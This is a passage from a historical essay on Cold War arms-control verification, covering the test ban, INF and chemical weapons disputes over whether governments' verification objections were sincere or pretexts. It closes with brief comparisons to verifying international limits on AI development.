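| Date | American position (inspections a year) | Soviet position (inspections a year) |
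|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none by the end of the year |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Mid-1963 | 7 | 2 or 3, withdrawn on 2 July |

The figure of 20 came from an American plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose the Soviet Union hid ten tests among 100 of these tremors and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have had a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site with 20 visits, 53 per cent with seven and 27 per cent with three. The difference between seven and three therefore mattered, but the United States had already given up more by coming down from 20 to seven. Inspectors would also have done better than chance, because other intelligence could have directed them to the most likely sites.

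Some participants thought five inspections was the obvious compromise, but the National Academies report that neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. Kennedy worried about the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress, and Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his credit with his colleagues by offering three. In Burr and Montford's account, Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviets would discuss only two or three. Even if they had agreed on a number, the two sides would still have had to settle how much access each inspection team would get.

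### Motives in Washington and Moscow

Some American opponents of a ban wanted to keep testing whether or not the Soviet Union complied. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, argued that the United States could stay ahead in every area of nuclear weapons only by testing energetically in all environments. No number of inspections could have met that objection. Edward Teller, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, supported continued testing and argued that secret tests would make a ban unworkable. In 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the laboratories, suggested that even 100 inspections a year would not be quite enough.

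Other officials were willing to accept some risk of cheating. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, would have settled for an imperfect system that deterred violations. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought a full ban would probably favour the United States because it was ahead, and that the country would be at greater risk without a treaty than with one. Kennedy's own negotiators reduced their demands as seismology improved, as a government with sincere doubts should. But the Senate would have had to approve any treaty, and conservative Republicans there insisted on ironclad verification.

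Khrushchev said the Western scientists who wanted inspections were government employees trying to bring spies into his country. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". His fear of this transparency cost was reasonable. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to qualified observers, and the KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given the West important secrets about Soviet forces.

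But fear of spies does not fully explain the Soviet position, because the Soviet military also wanted to test. On 1 September 1961, while the talks were still going on, the Soviet Union began a series of 30 atmospheric explosions in 60 days. Officials in both countries had honest reasons to worry about verification, and both military establishments would have opposed a full ban anyway.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and proposed a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty ten days after they met in Moscow. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each government could monitor without entering the other's territory, so the difficulty of verification seems to explain why it left out underground tests. But leaving them out also let both countries go on developing weapons, and the American military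 had strongly preferred this version. The Joint Chiefs supported it after Kennedy promised, among other things, to keep up a comprehensive programme of underground tests.

### The 150-kiloton limit and the talks of 1977 to 1980

In 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* by Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine (1993), the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored all three limits. The highest limit probably won because it interfered least with American weapons programmes.

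President Jimmy Carter tried for a full ban in 1977, and this time the negotiators largely agreed on verification. The United States and the Soviet Union would each accept ten unstaffed seismic stations that encrypted their data to prevent tampering. Either could request an inspection, and the other would have to grant it or explain why it was unnecessary. American officials had concluded that compulsory inspections were worth less than they had once thought, because no government would let inspectors visit the site of a real violation. Britain objected to hosting ten stations.

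The weapons laboratories still opposed a ban, but by then they stressed that the United States needed tests to be sure its ageing weapons would work, a concern that better seismometers could not resolve. Carter's officials put off difficult decisions to avoid endangering another arms treaty in the Senate. Hopes of an agreement faded after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the talks stopped after Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980.

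### Reagan's reasons for refusing a full ban

Reagan decided on 19 July 1982 not to resume the test ban talks. *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats On Test Ban* (Anderson, 1982), a newspaper column based on secret documents and intelligence sources, gives two reasons: American experts could not reliably detect Soviet violations, and the weapons laboratories insisted on testing up to about five kilotons to check the stockpile. Anderson thought the second reason perhaps more persuasive. He also reported that Reagan had asked for the exact size of a Soviet explosion on 4 July so that he could protest to Moscow, but nobody could tell him. This suggests that Reagan's own suspicion was sincere.

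In March 1983 Reagan told a news conference that "we have every reason to believe" there had been numerous Soviet violations of the threshold treaty, as Brian Green recorded in the Heritage Foundation's *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). But his officials also gave reasons for testing that did not depend on Soviet cheating. Eugene Rostow, who ran the arms control agency, said in 1982 that a full ban would not reduce the nuclear threat under present circumstances. Rostow's acting successor told Congress the next year that the country needed tests to develop and certify warheads.

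The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, put these reasons to the test. He had stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985, and on 5 December he wrote that American inspectors would be welcome to resolve questions about cheating if the United States stopped too. Time magazine called the offer deliberately vague, but Soviet leaders had rarely offered so much. Reagan suggested in reply that experts discuss verification. Time reported that he was not eager for a total ban, even if the two sides could work out the verification procedures.

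A White House statement of 19 December, published by the Reagan Library (1985), is more explicit. It says "nuclear testing will be required" as long as the United States and its allies must rely on nuclear weapons to deter aggression. A full ban remained a long-term aim, to follow deep arms reductions, much better verification, more confidence-building measures, a better balance of conventional forces and a time when nuclear deterrence was less essential. Perfect monitoring would have met only one of these five conditions.

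The White House had some reason to distrust a moratorium. The statement noted that the Soviet Union had broken one in 1961 with some 40 explosions. This precedent was weaker than the statement implied, because Eisenhower had formally ended the moratorium at the end of 1959. He had, however, promised to announce any new American tests in advance.

By the definition used earlier, Reagan's objection to a full ban was not a sincere verification objection, since good monitoring would not have removed it. But Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, notes that the administration openly announced that a full ban was not a priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily. The charge of pretext better fits how officials handled the narrower dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, which neither country had ratified but both said they were observing.

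### How large the Soviet tests were

Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials misrepresented technical uncertainty in order to protect continued testing. Both men worked for organisations that ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they had a stake in showing that seismology worked. Their case rests largely on how analysts estimated the energy, or yield, of an explosion. The analysts first measured its seismic magnitude, *M*, and then calculated the yield in kilotons, *q*, from

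*M* = *a* + *b* log *q* + *c*.

The constants *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known size, and *c* corrects for the local rock. The United States had drawn its constants mainly from its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. An equal explosion at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan produced larger waves, so analysts would overestimate its size unless they made the right correction. The same kind of error had appeared in a 1965 test in Alaska, where the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

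In the 1970s American officials described their estimates of Soviet test yields as accurate to within a factor of two. If the Soviet Union tested at exactly the legal limit of 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates should fall between 75 and 300. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators, told Congress in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured as within the limit, and an equal chance of being measured at more than 600. Soviet planners could not have known beforehand whether the estimate would be too high or too low.

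Averaging reduces random errors. If *Z* independent estimates are each accurate to within a factor *K*, their average is accurate to within

*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*).

Van der Vink and Paine use this formula to show that combining three kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to about 1.5. The formula also applies to a series of tests. With a factor of 2 uncertainty, the average estimate for four 300-kiloton explosions would probably fall between 212 and 424 kilotons, and for four 150-kiloton explosions between 106 and 212 kilotons. Even the less precise method could therefore expose a sustained programme at twice the 150-kiloton limit, as officials under Nixon and Gerald Ford had maintained.

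The American estimates of Soviet tests all contained the same error, so averaging them could not remove it. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted the need for a correction, but chose one only about half as large as the data suggested because it did not want to underestimate the size of Soviet tests. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations.

Green's argument that the Soviets were cheating did not depend on knowing how to correct for the rock's effect on the signals, because analysts could reliably compare explosions at the same site. Those after 1978 looked about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were at the limit, the later ones were at 300 kilotons. The later ones could be legal only if the Soviet Union had tested at less than half the limit for almost three years. Green did not believe this, because the Soviet military was introducing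 new missiles with very large warheads.

Van der Vink and Paine's account suggests an answer to this serious argument. Green calculated that the American estimates would have to be wrong by a factor approaching four for the Soviet tests to be legal. The error in Alaska had been a factor of 3.75, and the rock under the Kazakh site resembled Alaska's more than Nevada's in how well it carried seismic waves. The Soviet military may also have had less need for large tests after 1976 than Green supposed, because the limit took effect almost two years after the leaders signed the treaty, and both countries were free to test bigger warheads in the meantime.

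Later evidence also favours the Soviet Union. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, and seismic measurements from Norway agreed with four of them to within 30 per cent. This assumes that the journal was truthful. In its report of February 1990, the first Bush administration no longer accused Moscow of "likely" violations and referred only to what past evidence suggested.

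Green and Reagan were therefore probably wrong about the tests, but they had reasons for their belief. American instruments kept giving results above 150 kilotons, and the administration had other complaints about Soviet compliance, including a huge radar in Siberia. The reasoning that William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, gave in 1988 is harder to defend. He told Congress that the United States called Soviet violations likely because it could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, but a lack of proof that a country is complying is not evidence that it is cheating.

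### The seismic stations and the joint experiment

Reagan wanted to verify the threshold treaty with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. They calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration expected the result to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that seismometers could do about as well if analysts calibrated them with Soviet explosions of known size.

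CORRTEX was also inadequate for verifying a full ban, because it works only when the country holding the test lets inspectors drill beside the bomb, so it cannot find secret tests. Seismic stations inside the Soviet Union could help both to measure explosions and to detect secret ones, and private scientists had already shown that Moscow would allow them. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations around the Kazakh test site.

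Members of Congress proposed in 1987 that the US Geological Survey install 12 more seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having no hard data on Soviet explosions. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing data from stations on Soviet territory with CORRTEX results would serve no practical purpose. It also complained that there was too little data to support the accuracy claimed for seismic estimates. The stations could have provided such data, so a government that wanted to resolve its doubts should have welcomed them.

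After leaving a senior post at the Pentagon that year, Frank Gaffney wrote that some American officials saw the limits of CORRTEX as virtues. The more time negotiators spent on methods that could not verify a full ban, he wrote, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for one. White House officials privately described a similar strategy to *Scientific American*. These accounts show that some officials used the dispute over measurement to delay a full ban, although they do not show that everyone who doubted the seismic estimates had that aim. Nobody has produced similar inside testimony about AI.

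In 1988 the two governments tried out CORRTEX together on an American explosion in Nevada, with several dozen Soviet scientists watching. CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The American negotiator said the true yield was clearly below the limit, and the Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. The CORRTEX readings were within the promised accuracy, so they did not discredit the method. They did show that any instrument would sometimes make a legal test look illegal, which was also the best defence of the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations.

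Soviet motives were mixed as well. A Soviet official told Paine that his government went along with the American approach to avoid endangering talks on other weapons, after Gorbachev's moratorium had failed to persuade Washington. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that Soviet weapons scientists also liked CORRTEX because it could divert pressure for a complete ban.

### After the threshold dispute

On 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the threshold treaty with its new verification arrangements. Reagan and Bush had called this an essential first step before any tighter limit. But when Bush submitted it, his administration said the treaty would have to operate for an unspecified period before he would consider further restrictions.

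A sincere government could have reached the same decision. Measuring a declared 150-kiloton explosion is much easier than finding a secret one-kiloton test, so being able to measure declared tests did not mean Washington could find secret ones. That defence would be more convincing if Washington had spent the previous years improving its ability to find them. Instead, it had turned down 12 seismic stations and concentrated on a cable that was useless for finding secret tests.

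By April 1992 Russia and France had both suspended testing. In July Bush tried to forestall a stricter law from Congress by limiting the United States to six tests a year, which he justified as necessary for the safety and reliability of its weapons. In September Congress suspended American tests until July 1993, allowed no more than 15 between then and the end of 1996, and prohibited them after that unless another country tested. That exception would have made little sense to legislators who thought foreign tests would go undetected.

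American policy changed between 1990 and 1992, and no breakthrough in seismology explains the change. The Soviet Union had broken up, which made new warheads less valuable and reduced the harm that a secret Russian test could do. In the acceptance formula, this lowered both the value of racing and the loss from being cheated. Van der Vink and Paine wrote soon afterwards that a full ban now depended mainly on American willingness to stop testing, since monitoring was no longer a serious constraint.

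They proved half right. The United States held no more nuclear tests that decade. In 1995 the United States and France committed themselves to banning nuclear explosions of any size, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the following year, along with Britain, Russia and China. But in October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty, with 51 votes against and 48 in favour, short of the 67 needed to approve it.

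Opponents in the Senate said that very small tests could escape detection and that the United States might need to test its own ageing weapons, the same two arguments that Anderson had reported in 1982. A few days before the vote, Spring warned in a Heritage Foundation paper, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), that overly ambitious arms control often produces harmful results. George W. Bush, then running for president, attacked the treaty because he thought nobody could verify or enforce it. Burr and Montford write that by 2003 instruments could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability. The dispute had moved to smaller explosions, and the two sides still disagreed about whether secret tests of that size would matter.

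In her 1990 dissertation, Gallagher gives two reasons why disputes over verification persist. The United States and the Soviet Union treated verification as a contest, which increased each side's worries about cheating and spying and made a stable system harder to design. People who did not want a significant limit then made these difficulties worse. Her later book, also called *The Politics of Verification*, follows the talks into the 1990s. She concludes there that the end of the Cold War did not settle how much verification is enough. Gallagher ran a task force on the treaty the year after its defeat, so she was not a neutral observer of that defeat.

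Gallagher thinks governments agree on verification when the most important players at home and abroad want the limit and expect monitoring to work without too much burden. That fits the American record fairly well. The 1963 treaty let the Joint Chiefs keep their underground tests, and in 1990 the weapons laboratories were used to the limit, having observed it for 14 years. The treaty that the Senate rejected in 1999 would have ended explosive testing altogether.

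## Other Cold War cases in which the objection was tested

In several other Cold War negotiations, a government was offered much of the monitoring it had demanded, or found a new way to get it. What it did next helps show whether its objection was sincere. Some governments signed a treaty, while others abandoned their own proposals or realized that they did not want foreign inspectors on their own territory.

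### Inspection and espionage

The first American plan to control nuclear weapons made verification a condition of disarmament. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to take charge of atomic energy. The United States would give up control of its own programme in stages, but only once the inspection system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons first and then work out how to check the ban. Krass explains in his study for SIPRI that the Americans thought a promise to disarm meant little without controls, while the Soviet Union regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage.

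Each country proposed the order that suited it. Only the United States had nuclear weapons in 1946, so Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before they could check whether anyone else was building them.

The Soviet Union softened its position after its leadership changed in 1953. On 10 May 1955 its delegation to the UN disarmament talks offered to allow international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields in the first stage of disarmament. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, welcomed this as a reversal, although he thought the inspections still fell short of the minimum. A week later the United States suspended the talks, against Soviet wishes. The talks never resumed, and the United States withdrew its own proposals on levels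 of disarmament. If it had doubted only Soviet compliance, it could reasonably have asked for more inspectors, but it would have had little reason to abandon its own proposed limits.

In July Eisenhower proposed a different plan, Open Skies, which would have let each country photograph the other's territory from the air. Krass cites documents showing that American leaders sincerely feared a surprise attack, and that the United States had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but did not know where all the targets were. Aerial photographs would have reassured the Americans and also helped them locate those targets. The Soviet Union was the weaker power and depended on secrecy for protection, so its complaint about espionage was well founded.

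This objection was to how much inspection would reveal, not to all inspectors. Krass cites a count in which six of nine Soviet verification proposals included intrusive monitoring, compared with 20 of 22 American ones. But both sides made some of these proposals expecting the other to refuse, so the count is weak evidence of what either would have accepted.

### Counting what satellites could see

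The Soviet Union also objected to American reconnaissance satellites, then dropped the complaint in 1963 without explanation. Another chapter of Krass's study, SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, suggests that Soviet leaders had realised how useful their own satellites would be. It probably also helped that Washington did not officially admit from 1961 to 1978 that it was photographing Soviet territory, so Moscow never had to defend its tolerance in public.

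Satellites made the strategic arms agreements of 1972 possible. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement limited the launchers for long-range missiles, such as underground silos and submarine tubes. Both relied on satellites and other "national technical means" instead of inspectors. The term first appeared in the ABM Treaty, and the negotiators never defined it. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide weapons from it.

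The negotiators limited launchers largely because satellites could count them. Antonia Chayes (2006), a former under secretary of the US Air Force, writes in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that satellites gave an adequate picture of nuclear forces because the weapons were large and fixed. She recalls that the two countries even opened silo roofs as a satellite passed over. Satellites were much less help in counting the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, and the agreements did not limit those.

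This is strong evidence that American concern about verification was sincere. The United States had demanded inspectors for years, but once satellites could do enough of the monitoring, it accepted limits on some of its most important weapons without inspectors. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) said that inspection would have only a limited role in future agreements, mainly as a supplement to national technical means.

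Later in the decade, Soviet negotiators similarly worried about cruise missiles because satellites could not tell nuclear ones from conventional ones. They reportedly offered to limit the encryption of signals from their missile tests if the United States gave up cruise missiles altogether. Krass thinks verification was probably a major reason for the offer, though the deal would also have stopped an American weapon.

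The drawback of counting launchers became clear as more missiles carried multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. A country limited to 1,000 launchers could triple its warheads by putting three on each missile. In 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz told his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, that MIRVs had forced negotiators to rethink their early focus on launchers, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

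MIRVs also provide one of the clearest examples of a pretext. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of the 1972 agreements, wrote that Nixon had told the delegation to "raise the flag of on-site inspection" if the Soviets proposed banning MIRVs. Smith inferred that Nixon knew Moscow would almost certainly refuse inspections. Inspections would have been useful, since satellites could not see inside a nose cone. But the United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, and demanding inspections would have protected them from a ban.

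The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, shows that the United States could accept very weak verification when it thought it had little to lose. ACDA judged the treaty worth having even though cheating would be hard to detect, because it thought biological weapons were of doubtful use and would not affect the nuclear balance. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the treaty, which showed how dangerous relying on that judgement was.

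### Anti-satellite weapons

The satellites that made these agreements possible could themselves be attacked. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov declared a moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration maintained that nobody could verify a ban and continued to develop its own weapon. SIPRI judged that the weapon's only plausible targets were Soviet reconnaissance and surveillance satellites.

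As evidence of a pretext, Krass cites an analysis that concluded that opponents in the administration would use verification as their public argument, although many of them "oppose the very concept" of a pact. The passage he quotes names no officials and cites no private documents. Other analysts thought monitoring would work, but their disagreement does not prove that the administration's doubts were insincere. Both countries relied heavily on satellites, so even a few hidden weapons could have done serious harm.

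In June 1984 the Soviet Union proposed talks on keeping weapons out of space. The United States accepted quickly and offered to look for verifiable limits on anti-satellite weapons, but it also wanted to discuss how to resume the talks on nuclear missiles. According to ACDA's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), the Soviets replied with preconditions that made talks impossible. The American offer is consistent with the claim that a complete ban was unverifiable, because partial limits might have been easier to check. Neither government had to respond to a monitoring plan that the other had accepted, so pretext is plausible here but not proven.

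### Intermediate-range missiles

The best-documented test came when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. At that stage they planned to remove the longer-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. On 12 March 1987 American negotiators asked that each country be allowed to place about 200 monitors at six to 14 of the other's missile facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. Inspectors would also be able to visit any suspect site at short notice, and the host could not refuse. An official said that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, but the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's. Few American officials expected Moscow to accept these demands in full.

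At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev had already agreed in principle to intrusive inspection, according to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, says the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting inspection at "any time and place". In April 1987 Gorbachev offered Shultz an inspection system that went further than the United States was prepared to go.

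Soviet negotiators were more cautious in their written proposals. ACDA records that their draft treaty of 27 April contained most of the American measures but not inspections of suspect sites. The Soviets also asked for measures the Americans had not proposed, including access to American bases in third countries and to private factories. By June they wanted to inspect suspect sites too, but the two sides disagreed sharply about which ones.

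On 22 July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide. A month later Reagan approved a proposal that dropped continuous inspection of missile plants and sharply limited visits to suspect sites. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the main reason was opposition from American intelligence agencies and European allies (*U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*). The agencies wanted to keep Soviet inspectors away from places where they might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany wanted to protect their own bases.

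Officials gave the worldwide ban as a secondary reason, and it did make monitoring easier. The main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three warheads. A limit of 100 warheads would have let the Soviet Union keep 33 SS-20s, so seeing one outside its base would have proved little. Under a complete ban, any SS-20 found after the deadline for destroying them would be a violation. The ban would also close the bases and factories that a hidden force would need.

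ACDA gave both reasons in the account it prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to ACDA, after Gorbachev accepted the worldwide ban, officials weighed the benefits of inspecting suspect sites against the drawbacks of letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive or privately owned American ones. They decided that narrower inspections served American interests better. The agency had good reason to stress the technical explanation to senators considering the treaty, so its admission about sensitive sites is credible.

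According to Time, some American hard-liners had seen the demand for surprise inspections as a way to make Moscow reject the treaty. The FBI and the CIA resisted the demand because they feared Moscow might accept it. Years earlier, William Colby, a former CIA director, had doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

Other doubts were sincere. An internal CIA note (1985) asked why the United States would want limits so sweeping that verifying them required inspectors, when the other party was so secretive. The note was private, so its author had no public audience to mislead, but inspectors would not have completely satisfied him. Thomas Dewey's *The Verification Issue* (1987), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation just after Reagan's retreat, still called strict verification perhaps the most critical part of any treaty.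 Conservatives who kept to the original standard when their own president relaxed it may have been sincere, although people who opposed any treaty also had reason to keep the standard high.

On 14 September Reagan presented the revised verification system as "tailored to a double global zero outcome" (Reagan Library, 1987), meaning a worldwide ban on both longer-range and shorter-range missiles. Washington had narrowed its demands but kept some that Moscow disliked. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Urges Stringent Rules to Verify Nuclear Arms Pact* reported that the Soviets were still reluctant to accept some inspections of weapons facilities.

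The Americans also brought back intensive inspection when they had a specific need for it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reports that Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, had warned that the same plant made the SS-20 and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty would permit. In October the Soviets acknowledged that the first stages of the two missiles looked alike. They offered to let American inspectors monitor the plant's gates continuously, and the United States let Soviet inspectors do the same at a rocket factory in Utah.

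Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history by Joseph Harahan (2019), reports that the United States could inspect 130 Soviet sites and the Soviet Union 31 American ones. The two countries had the right to conduct more than 340 inspections in the first full year. An official statement in the CIA's files admitted that the system could not rule out hidden missiles.

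American leaders therefore wanted good verification, but less of it than they first demanded. They were like the government in the earlier hypothetical that preferred inspectors at declared sites to inspectors who could go anywhere. Those who had hoped Moscow would refuse did not stop Reagan from signing.

### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

The Soviet Union had a good reason for secrecy while it was militarily weaker than the United States, but the habit continued after it caught up. Krass thought that by the 1980s it saw itself as an equal, yet a Soviet military journal still dismissed Western proposals for greater openness as "legitimized espionage". Weakness therefore does not fully explain its resistance to inspection.

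The habit had begun to change before Gorbachev. Late in the 1970s talks on a second strategic arms agreement, Soviet negotiators gave the Americans official figures for their bombers and launchers. Their chief negotiator said that this had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history". The change went much further in September 1986, when the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other countries signed the Stockholm Document. It allowed foreign officers to inspect large military exercises, and the host could not refuse. The signatories carried out only five such inspections in 1987.

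Gorbachev accepted more openness partly because he wanted agreements more than his predecessors had. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes the INF Treaty as all he could save from a much larger plan to abolish nuclear weapons. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev told him that only a major initiative would make the Reagan administration negotiate seriously, and that the necessary concessions would not harm Soviet security. The Soviet military supported the treaty, despite misgivings about some of its terms, because the American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets very quickly. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846.

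In terms of the earlier formula, Gorbachev valued the limit more than his predecessors had and probably valued secrecy less. Better monitoring technology does not explain his decision to accept inspectors, because their visits exposed Soviet forces more than satellites did. The old objection to espionage was probably sincere, but the obstacle was the loss of secrecy, which Gorbachev was willing to accept.

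### Chemical weapons

In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty banning chemical weapons. It would have required each country to open any military, government-owned or government-controlled facility to international inspectors at short notice. Bush said Washington would not have gone so far a few years earlier. The Soviet government quickly condemned the plan and compared it to the Baruch Plan and Open Skies.

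The Soviets had already agreed to permanent monitoring of the destruction of chemical weapons, so they objected mainly to surprise visits elsewhere. They also had reason to think the terms were unequal. The state owned almost all Soviet industry, while private companies owned much of America's, so the wording could have opened more of the Soviet economy to inspection.

In August 1987 Shevardnadze proposed extremely strict inspections of chemical weapons installations, missile sites and factories. Time reported that this prompted American negotiators to ease their demands on missiles. Chayes writes that Gorbachev went further than the United States would accept towards challenge inspections, in which one party demands a visit to a site it suspects. Neither account gives the detailed terms, so it is unclear whether the Soviet offer fully matched Bush's draft.

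The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 kept challenge inspections but allowed managed access. The host must let inspectors in, but it may cover equipment or restrict what they see to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. This lets the host reveal fewer secrets while still being inspected, although a cheater could try to use it to hide evidence.

The US Senate retreated further when it approved the treaty in 1997. Senator Jesse Helms insisted on 28 conditions. One gave the United States a right to refuse challenge inspections on national security grounds, and another barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Chayes wrote in 2006 that the United States had not used its right of refusal, but she thought the conditions undermined the system Bush had championed and set a bad example for other countries.

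Bush continued to support intrusive verification as president, so the Senate's conditions do not show that his original proposal was insincere. But many American officials and senators were less willing to open American sites than to demand access to foreign ones, and they objected to exposure as Soviet officials had for decades.

### The cases compared

The table includes the nuclear test ban dispute alongside these cases.

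| Case and objecting side | Objection | What would have met it | Was it met? | Did the position move? | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection from the Baruch Plan to 1986, Soviet Union | Inspectors are spies | Inspections that revealed less, or a treaty worth the exposure | Partly, under Gorbachev | Yes, by 1987 | Mostly sincere, because of the transparency cost |
| Disarmament talks, 1955, United States | Promises need controls from the start | Inspectors in the first stage | Partly | Away from agreement | Verification was not the only obstacle |
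| Nuclear test ban, 1958–99, United States | Secret tests could escape detection | Better seismology and access to Soviet territory | Largely, except for very small tests | Under some presidents | Mixed |
| MIRV ban, around 1970, United States | A ban needs on-site inspection | Soviet acceptance of inspectors | No | Not tested | Probably a pretext |
| Launcher limits, 1972, United States | The Soviets could hide missiles | Satellites able to count launchers | Yes | Yes | Sincere |
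| Anti-satellite ban, 1983–84, United States | Nobody could verify it | A monitoring plan both sides accepted | No | Slightly, towards partial limits | Probably a pretext for some officials |
| INF Treaty, 1987, United States | The Soviets could hide missiles | Inspections at declared and suspect sites | Mostly | Yes, with narrower inspections | Sincere overall, a pretext for some hard-liners |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1984–97, United States | A ban needs surprise inspections | Soviet acceptance of them | Largely, from 1987 | Yes, but with a right to refuse | Sincere, with a reluctance to be inspected |

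The United States moved towards agreement in both cases where it got most of what it needed to monitor missiles. In the cases that look most like pretexts, the Soviets never accepted the monitoring that the United States said it needed, so American officials did not have to decide whether to drop the objection. The evidence of pretext in those cases comes mainly from what insiders and analysts wrote about motives.

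### Which cases historians remember

That kind of evidence probably makes pretexts seem more common than they were. A negotiator who suspects his president of bad faith has an interesting story to tell in his memoirs, but an official who sincerely doubts a monitoring plan leaves a memorandum that attracts little interest. Suppose that 20 of 100 verification objections were pretexts, and that historians know the motive in half of the pretexts but only a tenth of the sincere cases. They would know of ten pretexts and eight sincere objections, so pretexts would make up 56 per cent of the known cases but only 20 per cent of all objections.

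The record is also much fuller for the United States. American officials testify to Congress, talk to reporters and publish memoirs, whereas Krass found only fragments about disputes inside the Soviet government. All the cases in the table with mixed motives or some degree of pretext are American, but the fuller record may explain this, so the pattern does not show that Soviet leaders were more honest.

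### How AI differs

Governments controlled the missiles in these cases, but private companies develop most frontier AI. Private ownership caused difficulties even in 1987, when Senator Dale Bumpers said Congress would have to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter private American plants, though Pentagon officials disagreed. An AI treaty would need access to many more private sites, whose owners could lobby against the treaty to protect their trade secrets.

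AI also changes much faster than missiles did. The INF talks took six years, including a break of more than 15 months, and the SS-20 was still the main Soviet missile in dispute at the end. AI companies would release several generations of models in that time. MIRVs are a closer parallel, because they weakened limits on launchers, much as more efficient training methods would weaken a fixed limit on compute.

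The nuclear balance also made some cheating tolerable. Time estimated that the United States and the Soviet Union would still have roughly 24,000 longer-range warheads between them after the INF Treaty, so Washington could accept a verification system that might miss a few SS-20s. The United States and China have no comparable balance in AI.

The American retreat of 1987 may still be relevant, because it began when intelligence agencies had to consider Soviet inspectors at their own sites. The United States and China have not yet had to decide whether to admit each other's inspectors to their data centres.
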